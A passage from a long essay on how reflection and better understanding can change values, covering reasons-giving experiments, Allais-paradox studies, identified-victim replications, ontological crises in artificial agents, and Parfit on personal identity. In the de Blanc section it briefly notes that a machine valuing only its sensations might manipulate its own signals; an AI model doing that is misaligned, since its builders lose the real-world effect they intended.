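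Nieuwenstein and colleagues also combined 61 results from this and earlier experiments. Twelve results significantly favoured distraction, four deliberation, and 45 showed no significant difference. The results in favour of distraction came from the less precise studies. The average effect was small but significant, at 0.15 standard deviations. It fell to 0.018 when they corrected for studies that seemed to be missing, probably because researchers had not published them.

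This is strong evidence against the advice to leave hard choices to the unconscious, but it does not refute the claim about reasons. Nieuwenstein and colleagues described each option in sentences and defined the best one by counting its good properties, so students could choose correctly using only those sentences. The jam and poster studies involved features that are hard to put into words. Students in the larger experiment also never had to say why they liked anything, and those who could deliberate as long as they wanted took only 23 seconds on average.

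The dispute does bear on how well people know their own preferences. Newell and Shanks describe experiments, including one of their own, in which participants rated how important each attribute was to them. Most participants picked the option their own ratings favoured, whether they had deliberated, been distracted or chosen at once. People seem able to say what matters to them, at least when the options come as lists of attributes.

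### When giving reasons does no harm

Wilson and colleagues argue that giving reasons changes an attitude only if the reasons that come to mind conflict with the original feeling. They stress that this is not an attack on introspection in general. Someone who likes a can opener can probably explain why correctly, because there are few plausible reasons for liking one. Even false reasons leave an attitude unchanged if they support the original feeling. For example, someone who loves a painting for its mood but wrongly thinks she loves it for its colours will go on loving it.

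They also cite evidence that people can attend to a feeling without disrupting it, as long as they don't try to explain it. The promise-keeper could describe what it is like to stand in her old kitchen without trying to explain why she should care. Sometimes, though, people want to disrupt a feeling. Wilson and colleagues mention speech anxiety and racial prejudice, and a person who weakened either by examining her reasons would probably be glad.

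Explaining an attitude also seems to change it less when people know the subject well. Wilson and two colleagues found in 1989 that people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing their reasons, while people who knew a lot did not. Knowledgeable people's beliefs about a subject are mostly consistent with one another, so whichever ones they happen to mention will support the attitude they already have. In the poster study, satisfaction dropped from 0.21 to −0.54 among the women who had taken fewer art courses, and from 0.14 to −0.02 among those who had taken more. With so few women, the difference between these two drops was not significant.

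The promise-keeper has known her friends for decades, which might protect her. But an art course gives a student both experience of pictures and a vocabulary for talking about them, and these studies do not separate their effects. Newell and Shanks note that expert tasters have words for distinctions that most people can't describe. The promise-keeper has plenty of experience of loyalty but very little vocabulary for it. If the vocabulary is what protects people, she is like the students with the jam. Her wish to keep her house looks especially at risk, because nearly everything she can say about the house favours selling it.

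### From posters to promises

The women had known their posters for only a few minutes, and the posters affected nothing else in their lives. A value that someone has acted on for thirty years is probably much harder to change by writing half a page about it. These studies therefore don't show that people lose their deepest commitments whenever they discuss them.

The studies may understate the danger in one respect. The women's reasons faded because nobody asked them to keep giving reasons after they went home, but someone who replaces her loyalty with a written rule intends to consult it for the rest of her life. Wilson and colleagues mention a study in which people analysed their reasons on four separate occasions, and their attitudes changed about as much as after a single analysis. That is mildly reassuring, but someone might consult a rule far more than four times in ten years, and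 the academic's ratings took a few years to displace her concern for her students.

A more informative experiment would follow people through a decision they already face, such as whether to sell a parent's house. Researchers could randomly assign them to four groups. The first group would write down its reasons for and against selling, the second would describe its memories and feelings without explaining them, and the third would write about something unrelated. The fourth would turn its reasons into a rule and consult it every month for a year. Beforehand, the researchers would measure how much each person cared about the house, using Arpaly's signs of caring, such as how readily the person notices things that affect it. They would repeat these measurements after a month and a year, and ask whether people were satisfied with their decision. To detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations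 between any two groups, they would need about 180 people in each.

If explaining a preference doesn't change it, the first group should end up much like the third. If explaining changes it for a while, as seems to have happened with the posters, the first group should care less about the house after a month but not after a year, and its members who sold quickly should regret it most. If the fourth group still cared less after a year and the first group did not, that would be good evidence that living by stated reasons can change a value for much longer than stating them once.

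## What people do when shown that their intuitions break a rule

The women who explained their taste in posters changed their minds without anyone telling them they were wrong. As people become more rational, they also notice that some of what they want conflicts with principles they accept. A person who then gives up the intuition may have corrected an error or lost something she cared about. Economists have studied such conflicts mostly with gambles, where they can prove that a set of choices breaks a rule.

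### The Allais choices

In May 1952, over lunch at a conference in Paris, the French economist Maurice Allais put two hypothetical choices to Leonard Savage, a leading theorist of rational choice. In the best-known version, the first choice is between a certain $1 million and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

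To see the problem, imagine a lottery with 100 numbered tickets.

| Ticket drawn | First choice, safer | First choice, riskier | Second choice, safer | Second choice, riskier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | Nothing | $1 million | Nothing |
| 2–11 | $1 million | $5 million | $1 million | $5 million |
| 12–100 | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing | Nothing |

Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option a person takes, so they seem to give her no reason to prefer either. Without those tickets, the two choices are identical. Weber explains in *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* that the second pair is the first with a shared 89% chance of $1 million removed. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, one of the axioms, or basic rules, of his theory, shared results like these should not affect a choice.

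The usual choices also conflict if we try to score the outcomes. Let *u*(*x*) be the value a person places on winning *x* million dollars. She prefers the certain million only if

*u*(1) > 0.10*u*(5) + 0.89*u*(1) + 0.01*u*(0), so 0.11*u*(1) > 0.10*u*(5) + 0.01*u*(0).

She prefers the riskier gamble in the second choice only if

0.10*u*(5) + 0.90*u*(0) > 0.11*u*(1) + 0.89*u*(0), so 0.10*u*(5) + 0.01*u*(0) > 0.11*u*(1).

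No scores can satisfy both conditions.

Savage himself made the inconsistent choices. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, describe how he later looked at the gambles differently, switched to the safer option in the second choice, and wrote that he had "corrected an error", though he still felt "an intuitive attraction" to his original preferences. According to Dietrich and colleagues, he changed his mind by looking at the gambles again, not by reasoning from the premise that rationality required him to obey the axiom. This makes it more plausible that he learned something, but he could also have become consistent by taking the riskier option both times.

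A person's original choices may be consistent if she cares about more than money. If she took the riskier gamble in the first choice and drew ticket 1, she would get nothing when she could have had a certain million, and she might hate that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $1 million is worth 1 to her, $5 million is worth 1.15, and getting nothing and feeling this regret is worth −1. The riskier gamble is then worth 0.115 + 0.89 − 0.01 = 0.995, slightly less than the certain million. In the second choice she would probably have won nothing anyway, so she would feel little regret. If we ignore that regret, the riskier gamble is worth 0.115 and the safer one 0.11, so both of her original choices fit the same values.

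This defence could excuse any inconsistency, because someone can always add a suitable feeling to one of the outcomes. Mindermann and Armstrong showed that any behaviour fits some set of values, so such excuses need further evidence. Reliably making the same choices is not enough. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues found that random error cannot explain Allais-type choices, but those choices could still be a systematic mistake.

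### Hearing the arguments

The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa has proposed that behaviour is rational for a person if she does not want to change it after someone has shown her an analysis of it. Dietrich and colleagues discuss this test, and several experimenters have tried it.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, describe a 1968 experiment in which Kenneth MacCrimmon gave people choices that tended to make them break standard rules, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that people in experiments like this often change their choices to follow the rules. The conversation can clear up misunderstandings, but people may also give in because the experimenter obviously knows more about the subject.

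In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people written arguments about their choices, including choices like those in Allais's paradox. Few people changed their choices. The study had only 29 participants, and the prizes were imaginary.

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Humphrey and Kruse have since confirmed this result by modern experimental standards. Humphrey and Kruse had 147 participants make a pair of Allais-type choices for real money, read an argument against their choices, and choose again. Those who had broken the sure-thing principle read Savage's case for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read Allais's case for breaking it.

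Sixty people broke the principle before reading an argument and 61 did afterwards, but many had switched in each direction. Of the 60 who had broken it, 32 now obeyed it, while 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it now broke it. If they had all read only Savage's argument, the experiment might have seemed to show that violations are mistakes. Since so many people changed their minds after one short argument, a good number probably had no firm view about these gambles.

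The violations also shifted towards Allais's pattern. At first, they went in the two possible directions about equally often. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violations followed Allais's pattern, and 11 went the opposite way, with people taking the riskier gamble first and the safer one second. No well-known argument supports the opposite pattern. People seem to have dropped the violations they could see no reason for and kept, or adopted, the ones they could see a reason for. But nobody read an argument for the opposite pattern, so we can't tell whether a clever one would have been as persuasive.

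### Whether the rule or the choice gives way

Some of the people in these experiments may never have accepted the principle that they broke. Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore first asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted their choices to follow, and only then gave them gambles. The participants saw six standard rules as diagrams, with coloured circles standing for unknown gambles. For each rule, they could either have it applied to their choice or choose for themselves. About 85% chose to apply each rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, then you prefer C to A". Only about 10% accepted these, so the participants were not simply agreeing to everything.

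The participants then made 33 choices between gambles. People who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, and people who had not accepted it broke it 24% of the time, which is not a significant difference. Finally, each participant saw every conflict between a rule they had accepted and their own choices, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or do nothing.

Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated part of the experiment online with 500 people, using only the independence axiom and its opposite. Under this axiom, someone who prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it after mixing both with the same third gamble. The table shows the percentage of conflicts people resolved in each way, leaving out a few less common responses.

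| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard rules, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Their opposites, laboratory | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

In the laboratory, people changed their choices more than three times as often as they dropped a standard rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck infer that many of the original choices were mistakes, though they are careful not to generalize. Independence, the rule that Allais's choices violate, did less well than most of the other rules. People who broke it changed their choices only 34% of the time and left the conflict as it was 47% of the time.

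The online results make the inference look weaker. Online participants were just as likely to change their choices to fit the opposite of independence as to fit independence. The opposite rule is absurd, so at least some of them must have been confused or deferring to whatever rule they had accepted. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that online participants paid less attention. Those who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%. Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either (27% and 30%), which counts somewhat against the view that more reflective people will side with the rule.

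One participant said that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and that they had changed all of them to follow the rule. This person may have had no clear preference in those cases and used the rule to decide. If so, they neither corrected an error nor lost a value. Some of the people who left a conflict unresolved were probably just tired, and others may have thought the rule was good but wanted to make an exception.

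Herweg and colleagues suspected that the absurd rules had made the standard ones look better by comparison, so they left the absurd rules out. They showed people all their choices under a rule together, and arranged most of the gambles so that people could see when they might feel regret. They also let people reconsider even if they had not accepted the rule or had not broken it. Their main analysis covers 237 people at the University of Bonn and four rules. The share of people who initially accepted a rule ranged from 40% to 83%, depending on the rule. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting and obeying the rule, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations that fit one of these descriptions were intentional.

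However, this figure includes people who never accepted the rule and so had no conflict to resolve. Among people who had accepted it at the start, the share of intentional violations was about 30 percentage points lower for each rule. It was 43% for transitivity, under which someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. It was 63% for branch independence, the rule that Allais's choices break most directly, but there were too few cases to show that this differed from half. So people who had accepted these rules showed no clear tendency to favor either the rule or their choice.

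The exception was dominance, the rule against taking a gamble that offers a worse chance of good prizes. Only 13% of clear violations by people who had accepted it were intentional. In one of the choices, both gambles gave a 20% chance of €30, but the better one gave a 42% chance of €9, compared with 38% for the other. The better gamble was worth 36 cents more on average, but it paid nothing whenever the other paid €30. Someone might reasonably give up 36 cents to avoid the risk of regretting a missed €30. About half of the people who had accepted the rule broke it at least once in two choices of this kind. Fewer than half of those ended up both accepting the rule and obeying it, though only a handful ended up rejecting it and still breaking it. The rest fitted neither description, which would include anyone who still accepted the rule but kept breaking it. Those who ended up accepting and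 obeying the rule may have wanted to avoid regret until they saw what it cost, or they may not have noticed at first which gamble was better.

Other experiments also give mixed results. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball asked 596 Cornell students about hypothetical retirement investments and showed them their inconsistent answers. After the students reconsidered, their answers were on average more consistent with almost all the axioms. Tosun and Navarro-Martinez, in *Mistakes versus Preferences in Games*, used a similar method in two experiments with 450 people each. In one, people played versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does. In the other, they decided how much to contribute to a common fund. The standard rule is to take the option that pays best whatever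 others do. Tosun and Navarro-Martinez concluded that most people who broke this rule did so because of their preferences, not by mistake.

These games are closer to the promise-keeper's situation than the lotteries are, because someone who cooperates may care about fairness or about the other player. The rule is based only on her own earnings, so following it would mean setting that concern aside. People may defer more readily to a rule about retirement funds because it leaves out nothing they care about, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure of this.

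### Compassion for one and for many

Giving to charity can create a similar conflict. Most people would accept that one stranger's life matters as much as another's, but many seem to feel more for a single person they can picture than for a large number they know only as a statistic. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) studied what happens when people learn about this discrepancy. They gave participants the chance to donate either to an identified victim, such as a particular child, or to statistical victims. People across four studies earned $5 for completing a short survey about technology, according to The Decision Lab's *How priming affected donation amounts by 96%*.

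People who had learned about the discrepancy gave less to identified victims but no more to statistical ones, so their giving was more even-handed but smaller in total. Small and colleagues conclude that deliberation leads people to discount their sympathy for one victim without producing any for the many. If they are right, someone who tries to make her compassion consistent could end up with less of it, even though her principle was supposed to be about caring for everyone.

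The evidence for this is now much weaker. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the research and found no support for the idea that people favour identified victims. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that they estimated that whether the victim was identified explained 0.0% of the variation in people's responses, with a 95% confidence interval whose upper limit was 0.3%. Even 0.3% would mean a difference of only about a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups of equal size.

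A separate study, *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024), also failed to replicate a 2005 finding that people are more generous toward a single identified victim. It surveyed 2,003 Americans online, and FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect* reports that they were no more willing to contribute when a single victim was identified. An online survey might not capture how people respond to an appeal in person. But if people do not favour identified victims, a lesson about that bias has nothing to correct, and the finding that the lesson reduces compassion is hard to rely on.

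The replications do not show that people care in proportion to numbers. Someone who gives the same amount for one child as for a million has no preference for identified victims, but she may still be showing scope neglect, which means failing to care more when more is at stake. Equal gifts are not always a mistake, since £20 may buy the same amount of food whichever appeal prompted it. The mistake is clearer if she thinks each child matters equally but has no preference between helping two children and helping twenty at the same cost.

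### Multiplying and dividing

Suppose the promise-keeper gives £50 toward treatment for a sick child on her street. The next day, she reads an appeal for a million children with the same illness and gives £100. If a million neighbours had each asked her about one child, she would have wanted to give each of them £50. So the amount she is willing to give per child depends on how many children an appeal covers.

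Yudkowsky's advice in such cases is to "shut up and multiply". She should work out how much the million matter from how much one child matters, and not consult her feelings about the total:

£50 × 1,000,000 = £50 million.

She does not have £50 million, so this can't be the amount she should give. But it suggests she should be willing to give up far more of her comfort than £100 would buy.

In a 2010 post called *Shut Up and Divide?*, Wei Dai asked why people should not do the opposite. She could start from how little she feels about a million strangers and work out how much each of them matters to her:

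£100 ÷ 1,000,000 = £0.0001, or a hundredth of a penny.

The £50 she gave for the neighbour's child would then be the mistake. Either calculation would make her consistent, so she can't use consistency to choose between them.

Both calculations correct scope neglect when she compares ways of helping strangers. If she has £100 to give and could use it to treat either two children or twenty, she should treat the twenty, whether she values treating each child at £50 or at a hundredth of a penny. The calculations give different answers about how much of her own money, time and comfort she should give up to help strangers.

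The best argument for multiplying is that she understands one child's illness much better than a million illnesses. She can picture what the treatment would mean for the child, but her feeling about the million would barely change if the number did. If she met the children one at a time, she might feel as strongly about each of them. So the view that people should follow their better-informed desires seems to favour the £50.

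Someone who prefers to divide could reply that a vivid picture may exaggerate how much she cares. Velleman's objection to Brandt applies here, because an accurate picture of a child and an accurate statistic can lead to different desires. She also ignores most of the appeals she receives, so the smaller figure may better describe how she lives. But if she divides, she has to believe that the child on her street is worth a hundredth of a penny to her, and she would probably be ashamed of that belief the next time she met the child.

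She may not have to choose either figure. Perhaps she gave £50 because the child's parents are her neighbours and they asked her. In that case, the gift expressed something like loyalty rather than an estimate of how much any child matters. Multiplying it would treat her concern for her neighbours as a general concern for strangers, and dividing it would discard that concern. She could keep it and decide separately how much she wants to do for strangers, while still counting twenty of them as more important than two.

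### Telling a corrected error from a discarded value

A person can test whether an intuition contains a value by removing what it might be responding to and seeing whether the intuition goes away. In the example with the €30 prize, the experimenter could lay out the gambles in the same way but promise never to reveal what the other gamble would have paid. Someone who had been avoiding regret should now take the better gamble. If she still turned it down, her choice would need another explanation, and it would be more likely that she had misread the gambles.

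Herweg and colleagues came close to doing this. They showed another 112 people only the prizes and their probabilities, without saying which prizes would coincide. Nobody broke the dominance rule. This fits the idea that people had been avoiding regret, but the new layout also made the better gamble much easier to spot, which could also explain the result.

The same method works for compassion. *Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues) describes a 1997 finding that people would rather save 4,500 lives out of 11,000 than 4,500 out of 250,000. This preference seems irrational because the number of lives is the same, but if the 11,000 all live in one town, someone may want to save the town as well as the people. To check, she could imagine that the 11,000 are strangers scattered across a continent. If she still prefers to save them, the percentage has probably misled her, and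 she can drop the preference without losing anything she cares about.

Experimenters could also ask people for the reasons behind their choices. A few researchers inspired by Allais did this in the 1970s and used the answers to judge how rational the choices were, and Mongin (2017) recommends reviving the method. People sometimes make up reasons, and may change their preferences to match, so it is better to treat their answers as hypotheses to test. If someone says that she was avoiding regret, the experimenter can remove the possibility of regret and see whether she chooses differently. It would also help to show her the best arguments on both sides before she revises her choices, since Humphrey and Kruse's participants saw only one argument and moved in the direction it favored.

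A person who corrects an intuition may keep or lose the concern behind it. Suppose the promise-keeper decides that she has been unfairly favouring the child on her street. If she cuts her next gift to that child from £50 to £10 and sends the other £40 to children elsewhere, she still cares about sick children and has changed only how she divides her money among them. If she keeps the £40, she may have a good reason, such as an unexpected bill. But if she has no such reason and gives less for years, she has probably lost some of her compassion, even if her gifts have become more consistent.

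## When better understanding removes what a value was about

A person may also discover that the thing she cared about was never there. Suppose the promise-keeper has pictured her dead friend watching from an afterlife, and wants to scatter his ashes at the lake because it would please him. If she then stops believing in an afterlife, she may still feel drawn to the lake, but she no longer thinks there is anyone to please.

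This is an ontological crisis, a term Dai took from the researcher Peter de Blanc. An ontology here is the set of things that a model of the world contains.

### The robot that collected coins

In 2012, Dai illustrated the problem with a robot that finds loose change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contains everyday objects, which obey something like high-school physics, and its utility function scores the states of that model. A prankster then replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The utility function takes a list of objects with shapes and colours, so it returns an error when given particles, and the robot crashes. The coins are still under the sofa, and the new model describes them more accurately, but the robot has lost the link between that description and its goal.

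Dai thinks people's values depend on a similarly limited model. In daily life, people divide the world into themselves, other people and "dumb matter", and treat all three as basic. They think of pain as if it were a label on a person showing the amount of pain. Selfishness is simple in this model, because someone only has to treat the item labelled "self" differently from the rest. A list of particles and their positions has no such labels, so someone who used only that list would have to work out which particles were her, and which of their movements were pain, before she could care about either.

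People who learn physics rarely lose their values, because they keep using their everyday model of the world to decide what matters and use physics only for particular predictions. Dai calls this "rather clever", but doubts that it would work in a future where people had huge numbers of copies or merged into group minds.

LessWrong commenters also distinguished things that are real but not basic from things that aren't real at all. Coins are real but not basic, because they consist of particles, whereas the promise-keeper now thinks that her friend in the afterlife isn't real at all. Her discovery seems harder to recover from. LessWrong's definition of an ontological crisis uses loss of faith in God as its human example. Dai doubts that this is a severe crisis, because a former believer still thinks that she, other people and matter exist. But her values may change more than her picture of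 the world does. If avoiding God's displeasure mattered to her more than everything else combined, her other preferences rarely affected her choices, and she now has to live by them.

### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a method for translating an agent's goal. He considers models in which the world is always in one of a limited number of states. Let *U* be the agent's scores for the states of its old model. De Blanc looks for a map, φ, that matches each state of the new model with one or more states of the old one and gives each match a probability. The agent can then score a new state *s* by averaging the scores of its old counterparts:

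*U*new(*s*) = Σ φ(*t* | *s*) × *U*(*t*), summed over the old states *t*.

In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five places.

To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second map, here called ψ, from old states to new ones, and tries to make each model a good substitute for the other. Let *T*₀ and *T*₁ be the old and new models' predictions about the effect of a step. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the step there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly:

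ψ*T*₀φ ≈ *T*₁, and in the other direction, φ*T*₁ψ ≈ *T*₀.

The two models should also agree about what the agent will see. A program adds up all the mismatches and adjusts both maps to minimize the total. The table shows the best map de Blanc found. He used only the goal of standing at the right end, and the last column applies his map to a different goal.

| Place in new corridor | Matching place in old corridor | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second place |
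|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should go to the right end under the original goal, as most people would expect. Under the other goal, the middle of the corridor is worth half as much as the second place, although the agent never had a view about anywhere in between.

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. His program started from random maps and settled on several different solutions, and he reported the best from ten runs. The method also needs too much computation for large models, but a faster computer would not solve the problem the corridor shows. The right end of the old corridor was also three steps from the left end. In the new corridor, these are different places, and the agent's scores do not record which description made the place worth reaching. De Blanc's map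 favours the end because the agent sees the same thing there as before. The promise-keeper was in a similar position, because her two rules agreed in every familiar case.

The method may also preserve too much. De Blanc wants the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on what their states are called, and to match models exactly if they have the same structure. In the promise-keeper's old model, she goes to the lake and pleases her friend, or stays at home and disappoints him. In the new one, she goes or stays, and nobody is watching. Everything she can do or see is the same in both, so the map matches going with going and gives the trip its full original value. But she wanted to please him, and she now thinks she can't. So a translation can preserve all her predictions and still omit what she cared about, if what she cared about never affected anything she saw.

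An agent that valued only its own sensations would avoid the crisis, because its sensations would be the same whichever model it used to explain them. De Blanc rejects this solution for machines because their builders want them to change the world, and a machine that valued only its sensations might manipulate its own signals instead. The solution would not help the promise-keeper either, since she wanted her friend to be pleased, not just to feel as if he were.

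### Concepts that are sure to carry over

For some concepts, a translation provably exists. Wentworth and Lorell (*Natural Latents*, 2025) consider two agents whose models make the same predictions about certain observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. They ask when one agent can be sure of recovering its own hidden variable from the other's.

Temperature is their standard example. Take two well-separated parts of a gas that has reached an even temperature, and let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the detailed states of the parts. Temperature meets two conditions:

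- *Mediation*: once someone knows the temperature, learning *X*₁ tells her nothing more about *X*₂.
- *Redundancy*: she can work out the temperature from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

Suppose another agent uses a different hidden variable that also accounts for everything the two parts have in common. That variable must determine the temperature too, because either part alone reveals it. Wentworth and Lorell also show that no weaker condition would guarantee a translation. The other agent could use *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as its hidden variable, so a concept that is sure to carry over must be recoverable from each of them alone.

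A new theory of matter is therefore unlikely to undermine someone's desire for a room to be warm. But there is not always a concept that meets both conditions, and whether pain or the self would qualify is an open question. The friend's pleasure in the afterlife fails the redundancy condition, because nothing the promise-keeper can observe would reveal it. Even if a concept carries over, she still has to decide whether to keep caring about it.

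### Rescuing the value

Yudkowsky thinks that when one thing turns out to consist of another, people should by default feel about the second as they felt about the first. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, he imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and want the world to be warm, not just to feel warm themselves. Scientists then prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. These people feel nothing when they picture particles bumping into one another, so they may conclude that heat doesn't exist. Yudkowsky replies that the warm water is still there, and that the motion of its particles is its heat, just as a sock is woven threads. Their emotions won't transfer automatically, but they can make a habit of imagining warmth whenever they think of moving particles.

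This is advice about what to value, and Yudkowsky does not claim to prove it. Someone who stopped caring about warmth would be consistent, and so would someone who learned to care about the motion of particles, so a confused person can't use consistency to choose between them. She couldn't use it to choose between multiplying and dividing her compassion either. Yudkowsky appeals to her sense that it would be strange to value nothing just because the universe doesn't work the way her feelings represent it.

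He suggests that a good rescue should look like something she would have taken for granted if she had always known the truth. This test works well for heat, but someone who had never believed in an afterlife might never have wanted to please the dead, so applying it could remove the value she hoped to rescue.

When a value rests on a factual mistake, Yudkowsky says a person can also go back to the feeling that came before the mistake. For example, someone who thought right actions were whatever God commanded might lose her faith. She could then despair, look for the closest thing to God, or return to her original sense of right and wrong and fit it to her new picture of the world. Yudkowsky expects the last option to be the most appealing.

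The promise-keeper could do the same. If she first went to the lake out of affection and only later began to picture her friend watching, she can keep the affection and drop the picture. But if she only ever went because she pictured him watching, she has no earlier feeling to return to.

Going back too far could also destroy values people would want to keep. Arbital gives the example of Christian theology, which seems to have helped people develop explicit opposition to slavery. Someone who went back past every belief with a religious origin might lose her conviction that people have equal rights. Yudkowsky leaves open which explicit moral beliefs a person should keep.

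### Whether a principled translation exists

Dai is less confident that people will find a good translation. Many people dislike arbitrariness in morality, so they would want any translation of their values to follow some reasonable principle. But evolution put the everyday model together piecemeal, and there may be no principled way to match it to physics. If other approaches to moral philosophy also failed, Dai thinks some despair would be legitimate. One commenter thought the difficulty was instead that too many translations would fit.

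Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) gives an example of a value with several competing translations. The example is a hypothetical AI system whose programmer thought that only people who exist now matter morally, and that "now" means the same thing everywhere. According to relativity, observers who move differently disagree about which distant events are happening now. For events in distant galaxies, the disagreement could be centuries, and the earth's rotation alone could repeatedly change whether a person there counts morally.

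The system could resolve this in at least six ways:

- define "now" by its own motion;
- adopt a standard "now", much as people adopt a standard time;
- count only people born early enough for light from their births to have reached it;
- count everyone whose birth it can no longer affect;
- decide that the date of a person's birth was never morally relevant;
- work out what the programmer wanted his principle to achieve, and choose a new principle that achieves it.

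Defining "now" by its own motion seems closest to what the programmer said, but none of the six is clearly right.

The first four would give the same answers about practically everyone on earth, where differences over "now" last only a fraction of a second. So the programmer's value was definite in the cases he had thought about, but it had a gap he could not have noticed without relativity. Dai's own sense of value has a similar gap in cases involving enormous numbers of people. If most ontological crises are like this, they are less destructive than the robot's crash, and people lose nothing in familiar cases. But some gaps concern more ordinary questions. When one of Dai's commenters said that applying morality was not a daily struggle, another asked when a foetus or baby becomes able to feel pain, and whether animals can.

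### Parfit on survival

People rely on the idea of a lasting self every day. Most assume that any future person either will be them or won't, and that the difference matters enormously. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argued that there is no deep fact about whether a future person will be them. On his view, survival consists only of physical continuity and psychological continuity, such as memories and intentions that carry over from day to day. Someone who knows how far these continuities will hold knows everything about whether she will survive.

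Parfit imagines that surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body, and that both resulting people are psychologically continuous with him. He cannot be both, because they are two people, and nothing could make him one rather than the other, so the best description is that he is neither. Yet this is not like dying, because his relation to each of them contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, and having two such successors can't be as bad as having none. Parfit concludes that what matters in survival is psychological connection, not identity.

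He also imagines a machine that destroys his body and makes an exact replica on Mars. Many people would fear that the replica would not be them. Parfit replies that the deep fact they fear losing is missing from ordinary survival too. This could reassure them that the machine is about as good as ordinary survival. But someone who still believed that survival without this deep fact is bad could conclude that ordinary survival is about as bad as being destroyed and copied. Both conclusions fit the same facts, so the facts alone don't settle how she should feel about living until tomorrow.

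Under Yudkowsky's default, she would care about these continuities as much as she had cared about survival. Parfit reports that he came to care less. His life had seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, but when he changed his view, the walls disappeared. He became less concerned about the rest of his own life and more concerned about other people, and his death seemed "less bad". He was glad of this, but noted that others may be affected differently. David Hume fell into despair when he thought hard about his own sceptical arguments, and recovered by dining and playing backgammon with his friends.

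Whether Parfit lost a value depends on what his concern had been about. In Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), he separates several kinds of concern for one's own future. A mother may care more about her child's future pain than about her own, but she cannot anticipate feeling her child's pain. Parfit thinks the anticipation of one's own pain may depend partly on false beliefs about identity and might weaken without them. A person could still want to live because she is best placed to finish her projects, or care about her future self as she cares about a friend. Better understanding could therefore remove one part of her concern for herself and leave the others. According to Parfit, his opponent Mark Johnston thinks metaphysics is always irrelevant to practical concerns, so Johnston would presumably expect it to undermine none of them.

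Parfit also distinguishes changing an attitude from changing one's mind about whether it is justified. He sometimes wants to kick his car, though he knows this is irrational. He thinks that refusing to endorse anger helps make it weaker and shorter. He expects always to have some doubts about his conclusions on survival, at a level his arguments do not reach. He compares these doubts to the fear he feels when he looks down from the top of a skyscraper, even though he knows he is safe.

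### Fear of death among Tibetan monastics

Parfit reported only his own change of feeling. In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) looked for a similar effect among people whose religion teaches that there is no lasting self. Buddhist philosophers hold that fear of death depends on the illusion of a lasting self, so the researchers expected Tibetan monastics, who have studied this doctrine most, to fear death less than other people and to be more generous.

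A group of 520 people rated how similar they expected to be to their present selves in a week, a year and five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). They also rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that they have a core self that never changes. A larger group of 1,585 rated 31 possible reasons for being afraid of dying in a year's time. Four of these reasons concerned self-annihilation, including "the loss and destruction of the self".

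In another task, 1,181 people imagined that they had six months to live and a single dose of medicine that would give them six more. They said whether they would keep the dose or let a stranger with the same illness have it, for each of ten possible benefits to the stranger. The last column gives the percentage who kept it even if the stranger would gain more than five years.

| Group | Similarity to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Always kept the medicine |
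|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 | Not asked |
| Bhutanese Buddhists | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 | Not asked |
| Indian Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34% |
| Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | 3.11 (Christian), 3.33 (non-religious) | 26% (Christian), 31% (non-religious) |

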